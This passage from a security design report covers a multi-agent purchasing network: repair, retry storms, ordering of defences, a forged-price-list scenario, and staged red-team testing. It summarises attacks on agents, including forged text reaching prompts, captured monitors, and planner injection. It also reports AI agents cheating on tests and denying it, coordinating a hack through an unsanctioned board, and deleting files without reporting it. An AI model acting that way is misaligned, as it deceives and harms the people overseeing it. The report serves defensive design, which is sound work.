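MeshHeal is designed to repair agents whose work has got worse, and it leaves other failures to future work. An agent that correctly copies a forged account number into the notes still scores well. A captured agent could earn high scores until it attacks, and a lying reviewer could get an honest neighbour isolated. The comparison with neighbours also fails if they all decline together, as A's three workers would if their shared model got worse. It doesn't suit A's planner or payments agent either, because no other agent in the company does the same job.

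### Repairing a task while it runs

Two other systems intervene during a task, but neither keeps a bad agent out afterwards. *ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) computes running measures from the agents' logs, such as the share of calls that go to an agent already used, or how often a tool fails. If a measure stays beyond its limit for several checks in a row, an AI model reads the recent log and suggests a cause. The system then adds advice to an agent's prompt before its next call, such as to use another tool or stop retrying.

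The tests used a simulated sales company with ten agents and AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer apps. The faults arose from the tasks themselves, but about 60 percent of the sales requests were written to provoke failure. The agents ran on two small models, each with 8 billion parameters.

| Tasks and model | Completed without ResonAct | Completed with it | Healthy runs flagged as failures |
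|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Granite | 80.8% | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Sales, Qwen3 | 73.7% | 83.7% | 51.2% |
| AppWorld, Granite | 2.0% | 7.1% | 73.0% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3 | 11.3% | 16.1% | 41.7% |

Completion rose in all four cases, but the comparison did not include a version that simply retried the task, so the extra attempt may explain part of the gain. The reported repair rates are also puzzling. If 32 percent of detected failures on AppWorld with Granite had ended in a completed task, as reported, completion would have risen by far more than five points. ResonAct raises so many false alarms that advice is about the strongest response it could justify. IBM has included the detection part, but not the repairs, in a preview of a commercial product.

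Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe a program that matches the repair to the fault. It retries after a timeout, rewrites a malformed request, replaces stale data, and consults another source when two disagree. It is allowed a fixed number of repair attempts and checks each repaired result. They tested it by injecting seven kinds of fault into 100 invented tasks with simulated tools. The program completed 98.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for plain retrying, 93.8 percent for replanning from the start, and 70.1 percent for a fixed workflow. In a separate test that allowed only one repair attempt, its lead over plain retrying was larger (94.0 against 85.3 percent).

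In another test, tools returned wrong but plausible answers. Systems without a checker passed on wrong answers in 13 to 18 percent of cases, while the program with its checker never did. But the checker used the test's own criteria for a correct answer, and no such criteria exist for a real price list. When a live AI model chose the tools in a small trial, plain retrying, replanning and the new program all completed every task, so only the simulation shows an advantage for the new program. Babu and Agrawal advise more caution with tools whose effects are irreversible.

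### Retries that keep a system down

Repairs add work, which at a bad moment can prolong the failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as one whose effect persists after its cause has gone. The usual example is a retry storm. Suppose a supplier-record service can answer 100 requests a minute, and purchasing agents normally send 60. Each agent repeats an unanswered request up to three times. If a brief fault makes every request time out, the load rises to 60 × 4 = 240 a minute. After the fault clears, the service still can't keep up, so requests keep timing out and the agents keep repeating them.

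Even one retry per request would raise the load to 120, above the service's capacity. In general, if agents send L requests a minute and repeat each one r times, the service can recover by itself only if L(1 + r) is below its capacity. A budget for each task, like the one in Babu and Agrawal's program, does not guarantee this, because hundreds of tasks can use up their budgets in the same minute. The purchasing network needs a limit on retries across all tasks. If retries could add at most 10 percent to the normal load, the total would not exceed 66.

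*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade were metastable failures. A loss of capacity can also trigger such a failure, according to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), and isolating two of A's three workers would be a loss of this kind.

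To end a retry storm, the operator has to bring the load below capacity by stopping retries and discarding requests whose senders have given up. Agents should then return a few at a time, since readmitting all 24 at once could start the storm again. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes the same for tools, with one trial request after an outage and more traffic after each success. Bholani tested rerouting around failed tools in 19 scenarios but did not test this gradual return.

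### Who may order a repair

Whoever can repair an agent can also rewrite its memory, replace its keys and declare it healthy. An attacker who gains these rights can restore a poisoned backup or keep honest agents in permanent repair. ResonAct shows how an attacker might start to gain them. The model that diagnoses a fault reads the agents' recent messages, and its advice goes into another agent's prompt. Text from a forged message could therefore pass into the advice and reach that agent as an official instruction. Nobody has reported this attack on ResonAct, but limiting the advice to a fixed list of actions, like the one for runtime adaptation, would keep such text out.

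Older work on servers adds further safeguards. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, introduced regular restoration of every server, whether or not anyone suspects it. The system can then survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of its servers are compromised within any one short period. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, added repairs on demand. They point out that a compromised server might postpone its own restoration, for example by slowing its clock. In their design, a small trusted component beside each server therefore carries out the repairs and communicates over a separate network. As in the rule for excluding a company, it makes an on-demand repair only after accusations from f + 1 servers, where f is the number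 that may be faulty.

Restoring servers too often wastes capacity, but restoring them too rarely helps the attacker. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) describes controllers that decide when to restore a server by weighing the drawbacks of a repair against the evidence of a break-in. The controllers run in a protected area, separate from the servers they repair. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), earlier systems used fixed schedules or rules of thumb.

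Each company in the purchasing network can copy much of this internally. A's repair program should run on a separate machine under credentials that no agent holds, and a person should approve the last stage of readmission. No company has the right to repair another's agents, so the others can only keep a company out until it shows that it has repaired its own.

Repairs also reduce the number of participants available for joint decisions. Four companies can tolerate one liar, but only while all four are at work. If up to k of n participants may be under repair at once, the requirement that Sousa and colleagues give for general agreement rises to

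n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

Because k participants may be away and f may refuse to answer, a decision can wait for only n − f − k replies. Two decisions made at different times therefore share at least 2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k participants. At least one shared participant must be honest, or the two decisions could contradict each other. The overlap must therefore be at least f + 1, which requires n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

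Tolerating one faulty participant while another is being repaired requires at least six participants, but the network has only four companies. If one company is offline for repair and another may not respond, the companies can wait for only two replies, and two pairs out of four may have no member in common. Six participants could wait for four replies, and any two groups of four would share at least two members. The bound also assumes that participants fail independently, which is doubtful for three companies that use the same model.

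Six participants would also allow repairs on a regular schedule. The design by Sousa and colleagues restores participants one at a time and leaves a slot for an emergency repair after each, so restoring all six takes 6 × 2 = 12 repair periods. If a repair takes half an hour, each participant is restored every six hours, and an attacker has to capture two of them in roughly that time.

In an emergency, the four companies can repair a participant known to be captured without adding two more members, as long as the other three stay honest and available. The captured participant already counts as the one fault the system can tolerate. For routine repairs, the companies can suspend joint votes until the one under repair is back. Any exclusion already in force would remain so during the suspension.

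## Combining the defences

One defence can weaken another, as when the four companies suspend joint votes so that one of them can carry out a routine repair. The *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (2015), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warns that attackers can exploit the side effects of defensive actions, such as cascading failures. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, whose framework builds on MITRE's, describes 14 defensive techniques and notes that nobody can use all of them, in all their forms, at once. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which defence takes priority when two conflict.

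### Six conflicts and a rule for each

An attacker who cannot steal from company A may still be able to stop it from working by provoking false alarms that isolate its agents. A can limit this damage by automatically isolating each agent for at most ten minutes at a time, at most three times a day, and never at the same time as another agent with the same job. The attacker can then remove each agent for at most 30 minutes a day. Even if the attacker gets all six agents isolated in turn, A is one agent short for three hours, which is less than the full day that counts as a purchasing halt. Once an agent reaches its daily limit, only a person can isolate it. A captured agent may therefore stay connected until that person arrives, with only the limits on its rights protecting A.

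Adaptation creates configurations nobody has tested. Suppose A's adaptation program has ten switches, such as "hold payments to changed accounts" or "read B's messages every ten minutes". If it can set each one independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. MITRE lists consistency and the avoidance of cascading failures as difficulties when operators reconfigure a distributed system while it runs. A should therefore replace the switches with a ladder of, say, five tested levels, each forbidding something the level below allowed. If all four companies do this, they still have 5⁴ = 625 combinations between them. But they affect one another mostly through the links between their contact agents, so their staff can start by testing the 25 combinations on each link. A ladder is less precise than separate switches, so A may hold payments to every supplier with a changed account when only one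 account is in doubt.

Repair can let an attacker back in, especially if the program that repairs an agent also declares it healthy. NIST warns that attackers may use confusion during a recovery to gain a new foothold. In an example by Abuadbba and colleagues, a compromised repair agent prioritizes restoring service over staged containment and preserving evidence. In this design, a person who took no part in the repair decides whether to readmit the agent, and its rights return one at a time, with payments last. As a result, agents that are already healthy wait longer than necessary, and other agents have to do their work in the meantime.

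MITRE notes that defenders also have to balance preserving an attacker's traces against removing the attacker. A can cut the agent's access first, then copy its records, and only then clean them. Cutting access alerts the attacker, though, so A loses the chance to watch what the attacker does next.

Sparse links slow corrections as well as false claims. Adding more links would speed up both, so the companies should give warnings a separate channel that reaches all four at once. A warning on this channel can only hold a payment or mark a claim as disputed. It cannot supply a new account number, so a forger who breaks into the channel can delay payments but not redirect them. A captured company could still send false warnings every day, so a second warning about the same claim should have no effect until someone has phoned the supplier. The honest companies get faster corrections, but they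 will pay some invoices late and make some unnecessary calls.

Fuller logs help investigators but expose more private data. The CASPIAN monitor found clearly fewer attacks when it had only messages, but at the medical practice, a complete log would store the news of a patient's chemotherapy in another place. Encryption does not remove this conflict because, as MITRE points out, monitoring needs readable data. Each company in the purchasing network can keep its full logs to itself and share only the disputed claim, the time it arrived and the agent that sent it. It should keep its logs for longer than an attack may lie dormant, which was eleven days for the forged price list. This arrangement will slow investigations across companies, because an investigator has to ask each company for anything more.

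### An order of authority

These rules can be combined in an order where the measures that can do the least harm take effect first and fastest. This order is a synthesis that nobody has tested as a whole. The last column of the table gives the evidence for each part.

| Part | Speed | What it may do | Who can reverse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Every action | Refuse payments, tools and data outside the limits | The owner, by changing the design | Measured on single agents and small teams |
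| Connections | Always in force | Determine which agents read one another | The owners of both ends | Spread measured in small teams; the gain from fewer links is mostly calculated |
| Automatic measures | Seconds to minutes | Remove rights or links | They lapse if nobody confirms the alarm; otherwise a person | Stock exchange halts and simulations |
| Repair | Hours | Clean memories and rebuild agents | A person, from the saved copies | Tests of separate mechanisms |
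| Restoring power | A day or more | Return rights in stages | Any owner, by withdrawing them again | Older designs for servers |

Fixed limits and connections come first because they work even when nobody notices the attack. NIST similarly distinguishes techniques that depend on detection, such as changing permissions during an attack, from those that do not, such as dividing a network in advance. If a monitor misses the forged price list, every automatic measure triggered by its alarm also fails, but the gateway's list of approved accounts still applies.

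Automatic measures may only remove rights or let a temporary removal lapse, so A's agents can never hold a right that the owner didn't allow at the start. A has already calculated that an attacker with all the rights the owner allowed can take at most $40,000 a day. That limit therefore covers every configuration the automatic measures can produce, including those that nobody has tested. An attacker who captures the adaptation program can stop A's agents, but can't use the program to raise the limit.

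The bound covers theft, not stoppages, which become more likely as programs remove rights. Staff must therefore be able to place orders by hand.

An emergency can also seem to require giving an agent more rights. If A isolates its planner, another agent has to take over its work, but a program that can only remove rights cannot give that agent the rights it needs. The owner can prepare for this with a reserve planner whose rights already count as part of R_max. It stays switched off until a person starts it, and it uses the same gateway and daily payment cap. A has to pay for an agent that is usually idle and keep its software and records up to date.

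### Why the loops need different speeds

An automatic measure has to act faster than the fault it is meant to contain. Repair has to act more slowly than the automatic measures, because otherwise it responds to signals that have not yet settled.

Suppose A keeps a penalty score for each worker, like the one it keeps for its link to B, and three alarms have raised one worker's score to 2,424, past the limit of 2,000. If a repair program returns the worker after ten minutes, the score is still about 1,527. One false alarm, worth 1,000 points, then raises it to 2,527, and A isolates the worker again even though it is healthy. If the repair program waits about 25 minutes, until the score has dropped to 750, the same false alarm raises it only to 1,750 and the worker stays in service.

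A single loop that reacts strongly to everything would not solve the problem. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* describes a model of feedback in a population of cells. Stronger feedback reduced the effect of slow disturbances but amplified medium-speed ones, and no amount of extra feedback removed this trade-off. Delayed feedback can cause the same problem in the purchasing network, although agents do not follow that model's equations. Suppose A sets each day's checks according to the previous day's errors, and a forger sends documents every second day. The checks will be strict on the harmless days and loose on the days when forgeries arrive.

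Fixed limits do not have this weakness because they do not react. But they handle gradual change poorly, such as when a supplier's normal invoices outgrow the cap. The owners should review the limits every few months, so that each review can draw on a useful record from the faster loops.

### How published combinations compare

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call a market of AI agents permeable if a crisis can spread between it and the human economy in either direction. A completely sealed market would be useless, so they look for partial insulation. One proposal is a special currency for agents, with rules and possibly human oversight for exchanging it into ordinary money. Company A's gateway does a similar job on a smaller scale. They add that no single participant controls how permeable a market is. If A, B and C hold payments to changed accounts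 but D pays at once, the network's money is still exposed through D.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents might together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, before any single AI system does. It proposes four layers of defence for a market of these agents. The first layer is the design of the market, including controlled entry and exit points, identities tied to legal owners, and circuit breakers. The second sets minimum safety standards for each agent, the third monitors the whole market, and the fourth consists of law, insurance and international agreements.

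The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose fit the working order well. They start with local measures, such as higher transaction costs or limits on how often an agent may act, and escalate to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. But two features would be hard to copy in the purchasing network. The first is a central directory and enforcement body, which the four companies do not have. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who captured this body could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. The second is secrecy about what triggers a measure, which keeps agents from staying just below the limit. But if A hides its limits completely, B cannot tell whether A closed a link for safety or to gain a negotiating advantage. The companies could publish the measures and the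 way to appeal, and keep only the numbers secret.

The proposal also conflicts with itself, because a fee meant to discourage clutter would fall on useful checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for writing redundant data into a shared store. A second agent that independently confirms an account number would pay a high fee because its entry is almost identical to the existing one. They accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that such a fee would need a way of assessing value suited to each problem. They also say that many of the proposal's measures are not yet fully developed.

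The 4C framework, by Abuadbba and colleagues, sorts threats and remedies into four groups:

- Core: the agent's software, memory, tools and permissions.
- Connection: how agents communicate, delegate and decide whom to trust.
- Cognition: how an agent forms its beliefs, goals and plans.
- Compliance: the laws, policies and approvals that bind the system.

The forged price list involves all four groups because it enters a memory store, travels between companies, becomes a belief and leads to a payment that should have needed approval. A designer can use the groups to find a missing defence. At A, for example, a strong gateway and sparse links would leave Cognition uncovered, and the planner might still buy steel based on false prices. But the framework does not include an order for applying the remedies or a rule for deciding which prevails in a conflict. The paper describes the framework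 as conceptual and leaves metrics and tools to future work.

NIST's guidance is the most helpful on conflicts between defences. It assumes that an attacker will get in and stay for a long time, and organizes its techniques around four goals, which are to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble. NIST warns that dividing a system into segments can limit what monitoring tools see, and that combining diversity with redundancy increases the attack surface. For instance, if A adds a reviewer that runs on a second vendor's model, the two reviewers are less likely to share a flaw, but an attacker has another vendor to break into. NIST suggests that an organization may set its own order of precedence for responses, such as "harden, sensor, isolate, obfuscate". The guidance covers computer systems in general, so the rules about what agents may believe and pass on have to come from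 elsewhere.

### Three layers that share a flaw

Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers to be sufficient only if the ways in which they fail are largely uncorrelated. A short calculation shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

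Now suppose that 2 percent of attacks exploit a common cause, such as a flaw in a model that all three layers use, and get past everything. The layers fail independently on the other 98 percent. All three then miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percent

That is 21 times as many attacks. A fourth layer with the same flaw would lower the share of missed attacks only to 2.0 percent. Two layers with no common flaw would miss 1 percent, fewer than three or four layers that share one.

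Testing each layer separately would be unlikely to reveal the shared flaw. Each layer would miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8 percent of attacks instead of 10 percent, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small test. The share of attacks that exploit the flaw is also unlikely to stay at 2 percent, because an attacker who discovers the flaw will use it every time.

At company A, the document filter, the model judge and the program that checks claims might all run on one vendor's model, so a flaw in that model could affect all three. It would not affect the gateway, which is an ordinary program with a list that people maintain. But the gateway may share other causes of failure with the rest, such as one administrator's login that controls all four. NIST gives an example from conventional computing, where a remote backup server built like the main server is vulnerable to the same malware.

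### Protection that creates a new weakness

Removing a shared flaw does not make a system robust to everything. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano writes in *Cancer as a robust system* (2004) that living things keep working when disturbed because they have feedback, redundant parts that can replace one another, and modules that stop local damage from spreading. Such systems tend to lose function gradually as damage grows, but interference with the protective mechanisms themselves can cause catastrophic failure. In his review *Biological robustness* (2004), he argues that trade-offs between robustness, fragility, performance and resource use explain how systems fail.

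The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle had proposed a similar idea, that highly evolved networks can resist some disturbances and be extremely sensitive to others. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested this idea on three models of the cell cycle in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*. In some gene networks, the sensitive part is a small, densely connected core. According to *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity*, the many paths through such a core help a network withstand disturbance, but a large enough disturbance to the core can disrupt the network, and other processes can hijack it.

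In the purchasing network, the approved-account list has become such a core. It makes A robust to forged documents, misread scans and persuasive agents, because none of them can change where money goes. It also makes the people who edit the list, and the file of phone numbers they rely on, far more valuable to an attacker. A forger who understands the design will phone A's office instead of writing to its agents, claim to be the supplier and ask for an update to the phone number on file. A month later, the forger announces a new bank account, and A's buyer confirms it by calling the number on file, which now belongs to the forger.

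A can require two people to approve any change to a phone number, after a call to the old number. This adds little work, since phone numbers rarely change. The biological studies suggest a good habit, although they are not evidence about AI agents. After adding a defence, the designer should look for the fault that would now do the most damage and check whether the defence made it worse.

### The forged price list, twice

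We can now run the whole example in two versions. Both have limits, sparse links, automatic isolation, adaptation and repair. In the coordinated version, these defences follow the order of authority above. In the uncoordinated version, each defence is a separate program with its own goal, and none can overrule another. Both versions are invented, and the uncoordinated one is arranged so that every conflict does damage.

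On Monday, day 0, the forged price list arrives from the supplier's real address. The document filter and the check on new entries both miss it. A worker at A records the false account number, and A's contact agent passes it on to the other companies. An $18,000 invoice from the supplier falls due on day 11.

| Time | Coordinated | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday (day 3), 9:30. Nine messages about changed accounts raise an alarm at A. | The gateway holds payments to this supplier. A reads the other companies' messages every ten minutes. | The isolation program cuts off the contact agent and two of the three workers. |
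| 9:40 | A second detector confirms the alarm. A's buyer phones the supplier on the number on file and learns that the account is false. | The last worker has 180 percent of the work it can handle. To shorten the queue, the adaptation program suspends phone checks on changed accounts for payments below $20,000. |
| 9:50 | A program isolates the worker that recorded the number and copies its records. The buyer sends a signed warning on the separate channel. | The repair program restores Wednesday night's backup, which contains the forgery, and overwrites the records of where entries came from. It readmits all three agents because they respond normally. |
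| 10:00 | B, C and D hold payments to the supplier and phone it themselves. | The agents repeat the false number. A new alarm sounds, and the isolation program cuts them off again. |
| 10:30 | The repair program traces the number to Monday and removes it, along with everything that depends on it. Staff restart the contact agent with an empty conversation. | B's buyer has phoned the supplier and sends a warning. Because it mentions a changed account, A's monitor counts it as an attack and closes the link to B. |
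| Afternoon | A fresh copy of the worker reads the forged list in a test and treats the number as unconfirmed. | A's staff cannot tell where the number came from, so they email B their full message logs, which include A's confidential prices. |
| Friday (day 4) | The worker returns, and a reviewer checks everything it writes. | Isolation and repair keep undoing each other. B runs the same programs, and neither company places an order all day. In the evening, staff switch off the isolation program. |
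| Day 11 | The gateway pays $18,000 into the supplier's real account. | The phone checks are still suspended, and the payments agent sends $18,000 to the forger. |

All three losses that the owners had agreed to prevent occurred in the uncoordinated version: a misdirected payment, a price leak and a purchasing halt. Yet most of its programs did what their builders intended. The isolation program cut off agents that were spreading a false claim, the adaptation program shortened a queue, and the repair program restored agents quickly.

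None of the losses occur in the coordinated version. Each company does have to spend time on a phone call, payments to one supplier are delayed, and one of A's workers has reduced rights for several days. A must also recheck some records. If the repair program could not trace what depended on the false number, A would have to restore Sunday night's backup and check about 120 entries, which would take about three days at 40 a day.

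Even if the alarm on Thursday had never sounded, the forger would still have received nothing on day 11 in the coordinated version, because the false account was never on the approved list. In the uncoordinated version, that protection depended on the phone check, which a queue-shortening program had the authority to switch off.

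## Building and testing before release

A reviewer could have found the flaw in the uncoordinated version of the purchasing network before release by asking which programs were allowed to change which defences. To answer that question, the developers need a written record of what they built and tests that check whether the record is accurate.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The developers should hand over five things:

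- The map of agents, links, trust boundaries and unacceptable losses.
- A list of limits, each with the code that enforces it.
- An inventory of models, tools and other parts, with fixed versions.
- The tests and their results, including the failures.
- A written argument that links this evidence to each unacceptable loss.

In the list of limits, the entry for company A's daily payment cap should point to the lines of gateway code that enforce it and to a test that attempts a $40,001 payment. If an entry points only to a sentence in an agent's prompt, the reviewer should treat the limit as missing, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

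The inventory should list exact versions because a test result holds only for the versions tested. It should cover models, prompts, tool descriptions, agent cards and alarm thresholds. A can store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. It can't do this for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so it should ask for a dated version and rerun a small fixed set of tests every day. *SoK* warns that one change to a system's architecture may alter several of its properties. For example, if A adds a reviewer agent, it also adds links and another reader of the shared notes. The test report should list everything that changed so that developers can trace the cause of a new failure.

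The written argument starts from a loss. For misdirected payments at company A, it could run like this:

1. Only the gateway can instruct the bank. Evidence: the bank's list of valid credentials.
2. The gateway refuses any account that is not on the approved list. Evidence: its code and the tests of that code.
3. No agent can edit the list. Evidence: the file's permissions, and an exercise in which testers controlled all six agents and failed to change it.
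4. People approve an account only after calling the supplier on a number already on file. Evidence: the call records.

The fourth step assumes that the number on file is right, so the reviewer should also ask for proof that changing a number takes two people. The argument about price leaks will be weaker, because it depends partly on an AI model that removes confidential data before the contact agent sees it. A reviewer can work out from the gateway's code what it will do with any account number, but can only sample what a model does, so testing for price leaks needs many more runs.

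### From single agents to a limited trial

The tests should go from small and cheap to large and realistic:

1. Single agents. Each agent reads ordinary and hostile documents, with no live tools.
2. Pairs across trust boundaries. For example, A's contact agent exchanges messages with B's while testers control B's.
3. The whole system in simulation. All 24 agents work with a simulated bank, simulated suppliers and a steel price that reacts to their orders. The clock runs fast, so that an attack that lies dormant for eleven days takes an afternoon.
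4. Injected faults. Testers put a false account number in the notes, stop a worker, swap a model for a weaker one or make the supplier-record service time out.
5. Adaptive attackers. People and AI models that know the design try to cause one of the three unacceptable losses, and change their method after each failure.
6. A limited trial. One company buys from a few real suppliers under a low payment cap.

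A failure in the first two stages is easy to trace, while the later stages reveal failures that occur only when many parts interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, also recommends analysing risk in stages. After a fix, the developers should return to the earliest stage it affects.

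Expert review of a design can't replace the fifth stage. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy network had gone through threat modelling and a security design review before the two models broke into it. Testers should target the staff as well as the software, since Schroeder de Witt lists phishing of a human operator among the threats to a multi-agent system. At company A, a tester could try to get a false phone number added to a supplier's file.

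The test environment also needs to be strictly isolated from real networks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Choosing combinations from the graph

Twenty-four agents form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. At 300 runs each, testing the pairs would take 82,800 runs and testing the triples another 607,200. Testing all larger groups is impractical, because if each agent is either sound or faulty, there are 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) combinations even when the order of the messages is fixed.

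Most of these combinations matter little because the agents in them never interact directly. If the agents in each company communicate through its planner, only 26 pairs exchange messages directly and 56 triples form a connected group. If the six agents in each company also share notes, there are 66 such pairs and 144 such triples. Testers can begin with the links that cross a trust boundary, then follow every route from an outside document to an action that nobody can undo. The route from a supplier's price list through the contact agent and the planner to the payments agent should be one of the first they test.

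If testers chose groups only by message links, they would miss some dangerous ones, such as the workers that share a model and the four planners that react to the same steel price. They should add these groups by hand, along with a random sample of unconnected groups in case the map is wrong.

### Testing the defences themselves

Testers can check for false isolation by replaying a busy but harmless day, such as the end of a quarter when all four companies order at once. Such a day can set off one of the warning signs that Venkatesh and colleagues use to find cascades. In a second version of the test, an attacker makes a sound agent look suspicious. The network passes if isolations stay within their daily limits and purchasing continues.

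In the captured-monitor test, testers control A's adaptation program. They first make it as aggressive as they can. It may isolate agents and lower the payment cap, but every attempt to raise the cap above $40,000 must fail. Then they make it report that all is well while forged documents arrive, and the gateway must still refuse the false accounts.

To simulate a failed rollback, testers damage the newest backup, hide the forged number in the previous one and stop the repair program halfway. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes that rollback is much harder than in a single-agent system once it involves memory and the links between agents. Agent A might restore clean notes and receive the same false number from agent D an hour later, so the test should leave D's notes uncorrected. Staff must be able to place orders by hand throughout the test.

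Testers should judge all this from logs and bank records, never from what an agent reports. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a set of cyber tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. NIST (2025) says that a test with an unintended solution may not measure what its designers think. For example, if a repair agent passes a test when a search for the false number finds nothing, it could pass by breaking the search.

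### What published benchmarks test

Four studies offer ready-made attacks. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attacked teams of four agents in fields such as law and finance. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which a planner gives instructions to an executor. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one malicious agent at a time in six well-known systems. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents.

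| Study | Material | Models | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 300 attacks of six types, 100 harmless tasks | Ten, none newer than early 2025 | Teams larger than four |
| Dong and colleagues | 84 tasks, 120 attacks, 1,680 combinations of the two | Attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models | More than two agents |
| An and colleagues | 1,356 cases built from 28 attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Several malicious agents at once |
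| Hagag and colleagues | 304 harmful and 142 harmless tasks | Six, mainly GPT-4o | Forged documents, malicious agents, monitors |

Testers at company A should first plant a fault in the planner, because a misled planner passes its error on to every subtask. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests with small GPT-5 models, harmful instructions succeeded 82 percent of the time when they entered through the planner's input and 61 percent when they entered through the executor's. With Gemini the gap was smaller (89 against 85 percent). Testers should then plant the same fault in each of the other five agents, because the planner is not always the most dangerous one to corrupt. When An and colleagues attacked CAMEL, the most dangerous agent to corrupt was the critic if the goal was to hijack the task, and the assistant if the goal was to steal data.

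A benchmark can count an attack as a failure even though it did harm. In tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, messages that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded in 82 percent of cases in one layout. Attacks by colluding agents succeeded in only 3 to 13 percent of cases on average in three layouts, but in several of the cases counted as failures, one of the colluding agents had completed its malicious task and the other had not. Company A would be harmed even if only one agent leaked prices. In another experiment, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, and then deleted them.

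Hagag and colleagues varied the arrangement of the agents while keeping the model and the tasks the same. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10 percent of harmful browser tasks. When a coordinator divided the work between two specialists, they completed 38 percent, and success on harmless tasks rose slightly, from 93 to 95 percent. The researchers attribute the increase in harmful completions to divided responsibility, because each specialist saw only a small step and no agent judged the whole task. No arrangement was safest everywhere, as measured by the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

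| Layout | Browser | Writing code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding ones in any arrangement, so good safety training can remove most of the effect. The effect remained large for Qwen3-VL, which went from 9 percent alone to 40 percent with two specialists. A's planner also divides work among specialists, so testers should check whether it breaks a harmful order into steps that the workers would refuse if they saw the whole order.

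Defences also need testing in the system that will use them. One defence tested by An and colleagues repeats the user's request to keep agents on task. In a coding team built with MetaGPT, it cut successful hijacking from 79 to 10 percent but raised data theft from 60 to 72 percent. The thefts were hidden inside legitimate tasks, so repeating the request reinforced them. Another defence cut hijacking to 12 percent, but the team completed only 7 percent of its harmless tasks instead of 58 percent. The researchers' own defence removes anything the task does not need from an agent's working information. It nearly eliminated data theft in AutoGen but raised successful disruption in AgentVerse from 60 to 74 percent. Company A should test each defence against all three unacceptable losses, while also measuring how well the agents do ordinary work.

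### Differences between models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, can help developers choose a model. One of its tests measures how often a single agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

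Differences this large justify dropping some models from the shortlist. Small differences mean less, because the test has only 25 scenarios and repeating a scenario adds less information than a new one would. Cheating rates measured in single agents may also fail to predict how a team behaves. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated among honest teammates nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Company A therefore has to measure cheating again in its own network.

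### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the network completes 300 test runs without a failure. If p is the chance of failure in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

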